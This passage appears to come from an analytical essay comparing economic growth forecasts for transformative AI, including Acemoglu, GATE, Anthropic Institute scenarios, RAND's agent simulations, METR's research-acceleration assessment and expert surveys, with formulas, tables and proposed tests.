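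A comparison modeled on the climate experiments might start with a run without AI, because the models differ even in that baseline. Modelers could then run one scenario in which the share of tasks AI can do jumps to 30 percent and stays there, and another in which the share rises by one percentage point a year. They could repeat each run with investment held at today's share of output, or with AI kept out of research. Every team would report output relative to its own run without AI, and would list capital and TFP separately. Agreeing on what counts as a task would be harder than running the models, most of which are small enough for an ordinary computer.

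The historical run is the hardest to copy. Climate modelers can compare their simulations with more than a century of measurements. Growth modelers can test their equations against earlier automation, as Jones and Tonetti did, but AI may not follow the same pattern. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) calls this the deepest limitation of such work. If AI changes what firms are and how they produce, parameters estimated from the old economy may no longer apply. The paper recommends relying mainly on conclusions that depend on whether a mechanism exists and in which direction it works, and reporting numbers only as ranges.

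### One model with three sets of inputs

The nearest thing to a common framework is a model of the American economy up to 2030, published in September 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to calculate modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, chosen to cover roughly the range of published forecasts. It assigns them no probabilities and says that none can yet be ruled out. The choice of scenarios deserves some caution because Anthropic has a commercial interest in how powerful people expect AI to become, but the equations and inputs are public, so anyone can check what follows from them.

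The model's formula for TFP is a version of Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × tasks affected × adoption × saving

The labor share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, is 0.6. "Tasks affected" is the share of labor tasks that AI can help with or take over. Adoption is the fraction of that work for which people use AI. The saving is the fall in cost each time they use it, measured in logarithms, so 0.30 means a 26 percent fall and 0.80 means a 55 percent fall.

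| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Saving, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain, by the formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14% |
| TFP gain, full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The gains are relative to an economy without AI, which would grow by 2 percent a year. All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all labor tasks. The 14 percent figure comes from data on how people use Claude, and the one-tenth figure comes from government surveys of American firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions.

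Acemoglu's estimate is very close to the modest scenario. His 4.6 percent of tasks compares with 4 percent in the scenario (20 percent of 20 percent), and his labor saving of 27 percent is almost the same as the scenario's 26 percent. The main difference is that he expects the gain to take ten years, while the scenario reaches it by 2030.

The modest scenario gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.7 percent, and the extreme scenario gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80, or 14 percent. The extreme result is twenty times the modest one because the extreme scenario has 2.5 times as many affected tasks, 3 times the adoption and 2.7 times the saving. On a logarithmic scale, each factor accounts for about a third of the difference (31 percent for tasks, 37 percent for adoption and 33 percent for savings).

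If only the share of affected tasks rises to its extreme value, the TFP gain goes from 0.7 to 1.8 percent. Changing only adoption gives 2.2 percent, and changing only the saving gives 1.9 percent. These three increases add up to less than 4 percentage points, but changing all three factors at once adds nearly 14. The rest comes from combining the changes, because higher adoption raises TFP more when AI affects more tasks and saves more on each.

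How many percentage points each factor adds therefore depends on the order of the changes. Raising the share of affected tasks adds 1.1 points if it comes first and 8.6 points if it comes after adoption and savings have reached their extreme values. Two economists could make the same three changes in different orders and disagree about which mattered most. Ratios avoid this problem when the factors simply multiply, because raising the task share multiplies the gain by 2.5 wherever it comes in the order.

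Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the three factors: what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. The 75th percentile answer is 3 times the 25th for affected tasks, nearly the same multiple for adoption, and 11 times for time savings. About 30 percent of respondents expected no time savings, even on tasks that suit AI. The factors contribute about equally in the three scenarios because of the values the economists chose, but the public disagrees much more about time savings than about the other two factors. The model gives a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent from the respondents' answers, close to the substantial scenario.

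### Why GDP rises more than TFP

In all three of the Institute's scenarios, the percentage gain in GDP is more than twice the gain in TFP. In Acemoglu's model, it is between 1.4 and 1.8 times the gain in TFP. The ratios differ because the Institute's model distinguishes tasks done by people from tasks done by machines. When AI takes over a task, the workers it replaces can do something else. The economy then needs more capital, and if investors provide it, output rises even where the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker.

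In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than without AI, and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent. By a rough calculation using the average of those shares, the additional capital raises GDP by about 24 percent, more than the 13 percent TFP gain. Higher unemployment, at 11.9 percent compared with 3.8 percent without AI, lowers GDP by about 4 percent.

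These results depend on how readily investors provide capital. In the main scenarios, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this response is faster than five years of saving at past rates would allow. They justify it by pointing out that AI computing is financed in a world market and takes only a year or two to build. They also ran a test in which they changed only this number.

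| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | 8.3% | 32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | +18.3% |
| No limit | 10.0% | 43.3% | +30.1% |

Moving from scarce to unlimited capital doubles the GDP gain in the extreme scenario and changes the wage result from a loss to a large gain. Moving from the modest to the extreme scenario has a far larger effect on GDP, multiplying the gain by twenty. Depending on how slowly the wages of office and professional workers adjust, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario ranges from 29 to 37 percent.

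Another calculation in the paper uses the same tasks, adoption and savings as the substantial scenario with scarce capital, but changes how AI affects workers. AI does 90 percent of its work without a person instead of 75 percent, creates no new tasks for people, and leaves displaced workers searching longer. The GDP gain rises only from 6.4 to 7.2 percent, but labor income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP. Economists who disagree about whether AI will replace or assist workers may therefore expect similar GDP growth and very different labor incomes.

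### Why the model cannot produce an explosion

Growth of 15 percent a year is far outside American experience but only half of Epoch AI's threshold for explosive growth. Research adds very little to this growth. In the model, research spending as a share of GDP follows the same path with or without AI, so AI raises research effort only by making the economy richer. In the extreme scenario, research effort ends up about a third higher. The growth rate of ideas rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

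The model's assumed return to research is ordinary (λ/β = 0.35). At that value, a lasting increase of a third in research effort would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, though this would take decades. The effect is small mainly because AI in the model does not boost research much more than it boosts the rest of the economy. Korinek and colleagues argue that physical tasks still hold research back, and describe their result as probably a lower bound.

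New ideas in the model also do not make AI more capable. The economists set the paths of affected tasks, adoption and savings in advance, so those paths already include any help that AI gives to its own development. The model therefore lacks the feedback that leads to an explosion in another model, which Korinek wrote with Davidson, Halperin and colleagues.

The model is also limited because AI can affect only cognitive work, which makes up 62 percent of labor tasks. With σ at 0.5, AI that took over all of that work could raise output to at most seven times its level without AI, even if capital were unlimited. That would be an enormous one-time gain, but growth would eventually return to an ordinary rate. Partly for that reason, the economists leave out robots and stop in 2030.

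Growth in the Institute's extreme scenario is fairly close to growth in GATE at the same task share. Output in the Institute's model is growing by 15 percent a year when AI does 30 percent of labor tasks, while growth in GATE passes 20 percent when AI can do 30 percent of all tasks. The models diverge afterward. In GATE, the task share continues to 100 percent and a growing economy keeps paying for more AI workers, whereas growth in the Institute's model fades as the remaining cognitive tasks run out. Similar forecasts at one date are therefore poor evidence that two models describe the same process.

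### Two changes to Acemoglu's estimate

The Institute's three scenarios share one structure, so they show only the effect of changing parameters. Moving Acemoglu's estimate toward GATE's assumptions shows the combined effect of changing a parameter and the structure. The two calculations below are illustrations and do not reproduce published runs of either model.

If the task share rose from 4.6 to 100 percent, so that firms used AI profitably for every task in the economy, and the saving in total cost stayed at 14.4 percent, Acemoglu's formula would give a one-time TFP gain of about 14 percent. The exact figure is 17 percent, because making everything 14.4 percent cheaper lets the same resources produce 1/0.856 times as much. Spread over ten years, this would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

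The structural change keeps the task share at 4.6 percent but lets investment supply unlimited AI work on those tasks. With σ at 0.5, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − 0.046)² times its original level, a gain of about 10 percent, no matter how many AI workers are added. Reaching that limit requires every displaced worker to move to the remaining tasks.

| | Saving fixed at 14.4% | Unlimited AI work |
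|---|---|---|
| AI does 4.6% of tasks | TFP up 0.66% | Output up at most 10% |
| AI does all tasks | TFP up 14% | No ceiling on output |

Neither change alone produces even a 20% gain, let alone explosive growth. Together they remove the limit, because no task still requires people, and investment can keep adding AI workers. Most of the gap between Acemoglu and GATE therefore comes from the interaction between the two assumptions.

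The table also helps explain why critics of the low forecasts blame different assumptions. To someone who already assumes unlimited AI work, the task share seems to make all the difference, because raising it turns a 10 percent gain in output into an unlimited one. Someone who already assumes that AI will do every task would say the same about investment, which turns a 14 percent gain into an unlimited one. Both are correct about the step they examine. Averaging over the two orders would not show how much each assumption contributes, because an unlimited gain cannot be divided between them.

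Once the limit is gone, the growth rate of output depends on how much people save and what an AI worker costs. If AI workers are expensive, growth could be no faster than today, so full automation and accumulation make explosive growth possible but do not guarantee it.

The conclusion about unlimited AI work holds for a wide range of σ. Unlimited AI work on 4.6 percent of tasks raises output by at most 7 percent at Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, and by at most 13 percent at GATE's 0.61. With σ at 1, there is no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in AI work on those tasks raises output by only about 11 percent. The result would change completely if σ were well above 1. This kind of conclusion is more reliable than any particular growth rate because it depends on whether scarce tasks hold back output, not on exactly how much.

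### Tools and agents in one growth model

A RAND report makes a larger structural change while keeping the rest of its model the same. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them completely. Output in Agent World is

Y = K^α · [A · (people + ω · AI agents)]^(1−α)

where ω is the number of average workers that one AI agent can replace in production, between 1 and 10. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought and how many agents each unit of hardware can run. In Tool World the term for agents is zero. AI tools make human researchers more productive there but do not add workers.

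Sytsma simulated both worlds from 2025 to 2045 with 1,000 random sets of parameters. Growth without AI averages 1.8 percent a year. Tools raise the average to 2.0 percent, and agents raise it to 5.8 percent. The median for Agent World is lower, at 4.6 percent, because a few runs with extremely fast growth pull up the average. The same runs affect the main result that Agent World's GDP is 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

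The low result resembles Acemoglu's, as Sytsma points out, but the two calculations include different effects of AI. Acemoglu counts cheaper production and leaves out research, while AI in Tool World helps only with research and does not directly make goods cheaper to produce. A model with both effects would predict more growth than either calculation does, so the similar figures do not confirm each other.

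Agent World also differs from Tool World in two ways, because its agents work in both production and research. Comparing the two worlds therefore gives the combined effect of these changes, but not which matters more. Two more runs, one with agents only in production and one with agents only in research, would separate the effects. The difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects would then measure how strongly the two changes reinforce each other, much as in the single-cause climate experiments.

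Growth in Agent World varies greatly between runs. In about 2 percent of them, it is slightly slower than in Tool World because agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce. In others, it is more than 10 percentage points a year faster. In a statistical analysis of the runs, the number of agents per unit of hardware explains the differences best. The share of output that goes into computing hardware and the agents' productivity in research also matter a great deal.

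Such rankings depend on how much the modeler allows each parameter to vary. Sytsma's range for agents per unit of hardware runs from 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of 1,000, and he describes it as highly speculative. Another parameter, which sets whether AI researchers make new ideas harder or easier to find, varies by only 0.03 in either direction, yet a change of 0.01 can alter the growth gap by one to three percentage points a year. With a wider range, this parameter might well have ranked first. Gillingham and colleagues reduce this problem by basing their ranges on outside evidence, but there is hardly any such evidence for AI agents.

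In RAND's simulations, then, growth depends on both the model's structure and its parameters. Allowing agents adds 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in the median run, and very fast growth occurs only in Agent World. But depending on the parameters, agents can add almost nothing or more than 10 points. Both worlds ignore the costs of the transition, and Agent World assumes that developers have solved the problem of controlling AI. Agent World also has no bottleneck between tasks, because agents can replace people in all of them. Adding a bottleneck would probably bring many of the fast runs closer to Tool World.

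### Three disputed questions

In a May 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Anton Shenk compares the models without running them. He traces the differences between their forecasts to three questions: which work AI can automate, whether institutions will let firms use it, and whether AI can automate innovation.

On the first question, Shenk presents Acemoglu as believing that AI faces a barrier at hard-to-learn tasks, and Korinek as believing that difficulty is continuous and AI will keep advancing to harder tasks. This is a real disagreement about the long run, but it explains little of Acemoglu's low TFP estimate. Allowing for hard tasks lowers that estimate only from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. It is low mainly because his task share is only 4.6 percent, and that share depends partly on costs and adoption, which are part of Shenk's next question.

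There he compares the OECD with Goldman Sachs. By his account, the OECD's economists expect regulation, licensing, liability and habit to slow adoption. In medicine, for example, a system that reads scans well still has to meet device rules, qualify for insurance payment and fit into malpractice law. Goldman's economists expect profits to overcome such obstacles, as they did with electricity. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well, since Goldman's implied saving of 60 percent of labor cost is about 32 percent of total cost at Acemoglu's labor share, close to the OECD's 30 percent. Most of the difference between the two forecasts must then come from how much work each expects AI to be used for.

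Shenk's third question is whether AI gives the economy a single boost or produces ideas fast enough to keep growth accelerating. He names Epoch AI among those who expect AI to automate the production of ideas. That description does not fit Epoch's GATE model, in which growth comes from investment in AI workers.

His list therefore leaves out two of the assumptions that separate the models most: whether investment can multiply AI workers, and how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back output. It also doesn't list the saving on each task separately, though this accounts for a third of the range between the Institute's modest and extreme scenarios. These omissions affect the tests he proposes, which are to watch wages in different occupations, adoption in regulated industries, and whether scientific output begins to rise with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers.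 If science failed to speed up, that would count against forecasts based on automated research, but it would not refute GATE, whose fast growth does not depend on progress in general science.

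## Testing the assumptions against data and expert forecasts

### Investment and growth

GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $448 billion in capital investments that year. The estimate includes their spending on things other than AI and leaves out other AI investors, but no plausible correction would close a 56-fold gap. Even with GATE's adjustments for research spillovers and investor doubt, which reduce investment, the planner spends about 36 times as much as the five companies did. If their spending doubled every year, it would not pass $25 trillion until 2031.

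This is strong evidence that the planner doesn't describe how people invest, but only weak evidence against the rest of GATE, because the equations for chips, automation and output would work just as well with a realistic investment path.

The same spending is also some evidence that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. If world output rose by the same percentage he expects for the United States, it would be roughly $1.0 to $1.3 trillion a year higher after ten years. The five companies spent about two fifths of that amount in 2025, and because AI chips wear out quickly, they have to repeat much of the spending to maintain their computing power. Acemoglu could still be right if the companies are overinvesting, so this is only modest evidence against him. It would be stronger if spending doubled again and customers paid enough to make it profitable.

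So far, customers are paying AI companies much more each year. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The acceleration comes largely from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold. The total will keep growing this fast only if Anthropic can maintain its pace as a much larger company.

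Output growth has been ordinary by comparison. American GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, and world output grew by about 3 percent a year. GATE predicts 23 percent for 2027. Karger and colleagues compare nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and others for average American growth from 2025 to 2029. Eight are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent.

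GATE's default path is wrong as a forecast, mainly because the investment it assumes never happened. If training runs keep growing at their recent rate, new automation begins only in late 2034 on GATE's automation curve, and the model predicts ordinary growth until then. Slow growth in the mid-2020s is therefore not evidence against how GATE represents automation or bottlenecks.

American total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 1 percent a year in the five years to 2025, but this is not evidence for Acemoglu's figure. He expects AI to add only 0.07 percentage points to annual TFP growth. The information technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite. An effect a ninth of that size would be too small to see in the national accounts.

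### Use of AI at work

Acemoglu expects firms to use AI profitably for 4.6 percent of tasks by about 2034. The Anthropic Institute estimates that people were using it for 1.4 percent of labor tasks in mid-2026, which is 30 percent of his total after about a quarter of the forecast period. Karger and colleagues cite a higher figure for a different measure, an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35 percent of American work hours in 2024. The two estimates could both be right, since a person may use AI for only a few minutes of an assisted hour.

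Economists expect use to keep rising. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues predicts that AI will assist 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030, or 8.0 percent if AI progresses slowly. If each assisted hour saved as much as Acemoglu assumes, 10.1 percent would raise TFP by

0.101 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percent, which is more than twice his ten-year total. His task share is therefore probably too low, though the evidence is only moderately strong because it combines a forecast with a loose definition of assistance.

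Acemoglu's assumption of a 27 percent labor saving has held up better, since it is near the middle of what controlled trials have found. If a large trial of ordinary work confirmed Tamkin and McCrory's estimate of an 80 percent saving, it would weaken his forecast far more than any of the adoption figures do.

Employment data are harder to interpret. Among the studies that Karger and colleagues review, one finds that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Another finds a similar decline among young workers in Denmark but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. A third finds that American employment has lagged in highly exposed sectors but wages there have not fallen. Better data would help settle who gains and who loses, but might do little to identify the right growth model, because in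 the Anthropic Institute's simulations, a shift from AI that assists workers to AI that replaces them changes labor income much more than GDP.

### Research at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on automated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings.

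The estimate is based on an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been gaining points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup to AI, but stresses that this is a guess.

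Davidson's model has this kind of feedback. If the index rises in proportion to orders of magnitude of effective compute, a doubling of its pace means that effective compute is growing by about one order of magnitude a year, up from half of one. Davidson puts four orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Covering that distance would take four years at the doubled pace instead of eight, even with no further acceleration, and nearly six years at 1.4 times the old pace.

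The finding is moderate evidence against any forecast that assumes AI's abilities will stay fixed for a decade, including Acemoglu's. It is weak evidence against GATE, in which better algorithms speed up later research only by making the economy richer. GATE could still produce a doubling if Anthropic's research spending had risen enough. The size of the speedup surprised even some people who expect fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt, the reviewer who considered GATE too cautious, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

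The result supports only limited conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. These tasks resemble those Acemoglu calls easy to learn, so the result does not challenge his doubts about the hard ones. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

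AI also still works mainly as an assistant at Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains in their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. If they were accurate and everyone had the same gain, a twelvefold rise in effort would have only doubled the pace of progress, which implies a λ of about 0.28. More likely, people overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster individual work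 runs into bottlenecks elsewhere in the company. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about large time savings that people or AI systems report, including the 80 percent from Claude's conversations.

Code output could help measure those bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, a company will produce only a limited amount of code however fast coding becomes. If researchers originally spent half their time on other work, the limit is twice the old output. This is the ceiling on output described earlier, with σ at zero. A larger increase would mean either that σ is above zero or that much of the extra code is of little use. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

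METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its view several times during the assessment. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the data cannot show whether research would keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips, which is the case that matters for a software explosion.

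### Observations that would separate the models

A fast-growth path can look ordinary for years. In Davidson's simulation, AI adds only 0.3 percentage points to growth ten years before full automation. A difference that small would be hard to detect, since the median economist in the survey gives an 80 percent range of 1.0 to 4.0 percent for average American growth from 2025 to 2029. If one model predicted 2.5 percent and another 2.8, and growth turned out to be exactly 2.5, the odds would shift toward the first model by only about 3 percent, assuming normally distributed errors with a spread matching that range.

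Growth in the early years is a poor guide to later growth because a small part of the economy can grow very fast without affecting the total much. If AI produced 0.1 percent of world output and that amount tripled every year while everything else grew by 3 percent, world output would grow by 3.2 percent in the first year, 3.6 percent in the second, 4.7 percent in the third and 16 percent in the fifth. This example ignores bottlenecks, which would slow growth in the later years.

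Other observations would distinguish the models sooner.

| Observation | If AI's effect stays small | On the way to very fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | Changes slowly | Falls as AI takes over tasks, while output speeds up |
| Return on AI chips and data centers | Drops to ordinary levels as they multiply | Stays high as they multiply |
| Spending on computing power | Levels off as a share of output | Keeps rising as a share of output |
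| Pace of automated research | Rises once, then settles | Keeps rising without a matching rise in staff |

Labor's share of output is the most familiar of these measures and perhaps the hardest to interpret. It was about 55.5 percent in the United States in 2025, and the median economist expects it to be 54.3 percent in 2030, or 52.0 percent if AI progresses rapidly. But the share can fall without growth accelerating, for example if AI replaces workers while saving their employers very little. It can also hold steady for a time when growth is fast, if spending shifts toward the tasks people still do.

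Returns to capital are a more direct test of the mechanism behind GATE. If companies kept adding chips and each dollar of chips kept earning as much as before, people would probably not be much of a bottleneck. Revenue is only a rough guide to these returns, because it leaves out costs and because AI companies may be charging too little or too much.

Spending on computing power is already fairly easy to follow. The five companies' investment in 2025 was about 0.4 percent of world output. Electricity use is a useful check on spending because it is hard to disguise. AI used roughly 1 percent of American electricity in 2024, and the median economist expects 4.0 percent in 2030, or 7.4 percent if progress is rapid. High spending would show that investors expect large gains, but it would suggest they are right only if returns were also high.

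For research, it matters most whether the speedup at Anthropic continues to grow. A single doubling fits almost any model in which AI is a useful research tool. A second doubling, with staff and computing power growing no faster than before, would be much better evidence for the strong feedback in Davidson's work. Separate measurements for medicine, materials and other sciences would also help, because faster progress in software may not spread to laboratories.

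### Growth forecasts under rapid AI progress

Karger and colleagues test the models differently, by asking experts what they think would follow from a given level of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran the survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents spent eight hours on it on average, and they included 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

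Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The AI has to be as cheap and reliable as a person, but the scenarios don't specify how many firms use it.

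On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. The growth figures in the table are median forecasts for American GDP.

| Group | Respondents | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth a year, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid | Growth a year, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid |
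|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

With an extra percentage point of annual growth under rapid progress, American GDP would be 25 percent larger by 2050 than in the economists' ordinary forecast. But 3.5 percent growth is still far below the explosive growth that GATE and the Full Takeoff Model predict around full automation. The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 don't really contradict these models, since AI would reach the rapid scenario only around the end of that period, but the forecasts for 2045 to 2049 do, because by then AI would have been able to do most work for nearly twenty years.

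Slow adoption, which GATE and the Full Takeoff Model both leave out, explains much of the difference. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects it to assist only 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. In written explanations, economists most often noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

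### Where the economists disagree

Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, but Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They combined each economist's probabilities and ranges into one distribution of possible growth rates, then split its variance, a measure of how spread out the rates are, into four parts. These are the results for growth from 2025 to 2029.

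| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Only about 5 percent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts lies between AI scenarios. Most of the rest is individual uncertainty, since economists would be unsure about growth even if they knew what AI could do. Nearly all of the disagreement between economists (16.1 points out of 16.4) is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

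The economists expect rapid progress to add little to growth, which largely explains the result. The published figures imply that average growth is about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than otherwise. A quarter of the economists give that scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter give it at least 20 percent. Raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds only 0.13 percentage points to expected growth, so even a large disagreement about AI's abilities hardly affects the forecast.

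If economists expected 20 percent growth under rapid progress, and everything else in their answers stayed the same, about 95 percent of the variance would be between scenarios. So Cunningham's conclusion could hold among people who accept a model like GATE but fail among economists who don't.

The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because respondents gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. By a rough calculation from the median forecasts, separating the two would raise the share between scenarios to 8–9 percent, which would not change the conclusion.

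A more serious difficulty is that each scenario combines office work with robotics. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Two economists could then expect different growth under "rapid progress" because they have different robots in mind, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small because most departures were in the same direction. Respondents to another survey, in February 2026, considered rapid progress more likely but forecast much the same growth, which gives some support to this conclusion.

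### How far a survey can settle the question

These forecasts are good evidence of what economists believe, and they show that a better forecast of AI's abilities would not be enough to make economists and modelers agree. They are weaker evidence about which model is right, because no respondent has seen an economy in which machines can do most work, and experience with electricity is relevant only if AI spreads in a similar way. AI might spread faster than electricity did, because firms can get it over the internet and it can help with its own installation, or just as slowly, because firms still have to reorganize their work and regulators still have to approve it.

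The sample is also a concern, because only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, although correcting for location and experience made little difference. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward them. To divide the variance, Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each person's growth forecast, which can hardly represent a small chance of explosive growth.

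Respondents finished months before METR published its assessment. Evidence of faster AI research might have raised their probability of rapid progress, but by their own reasoning it would have barely changed their growth forecasts. Evidence of fast adoption should matter much more. If AI reached the rapid scenario by 2030 and was assisting well over 24 percent of work hours, economists would have to give up their main reason for expecting modest growth. If AI became that capable but most firms still barely used it, GATE and the Full Takeoff Model would have to include the delays they now leave out.
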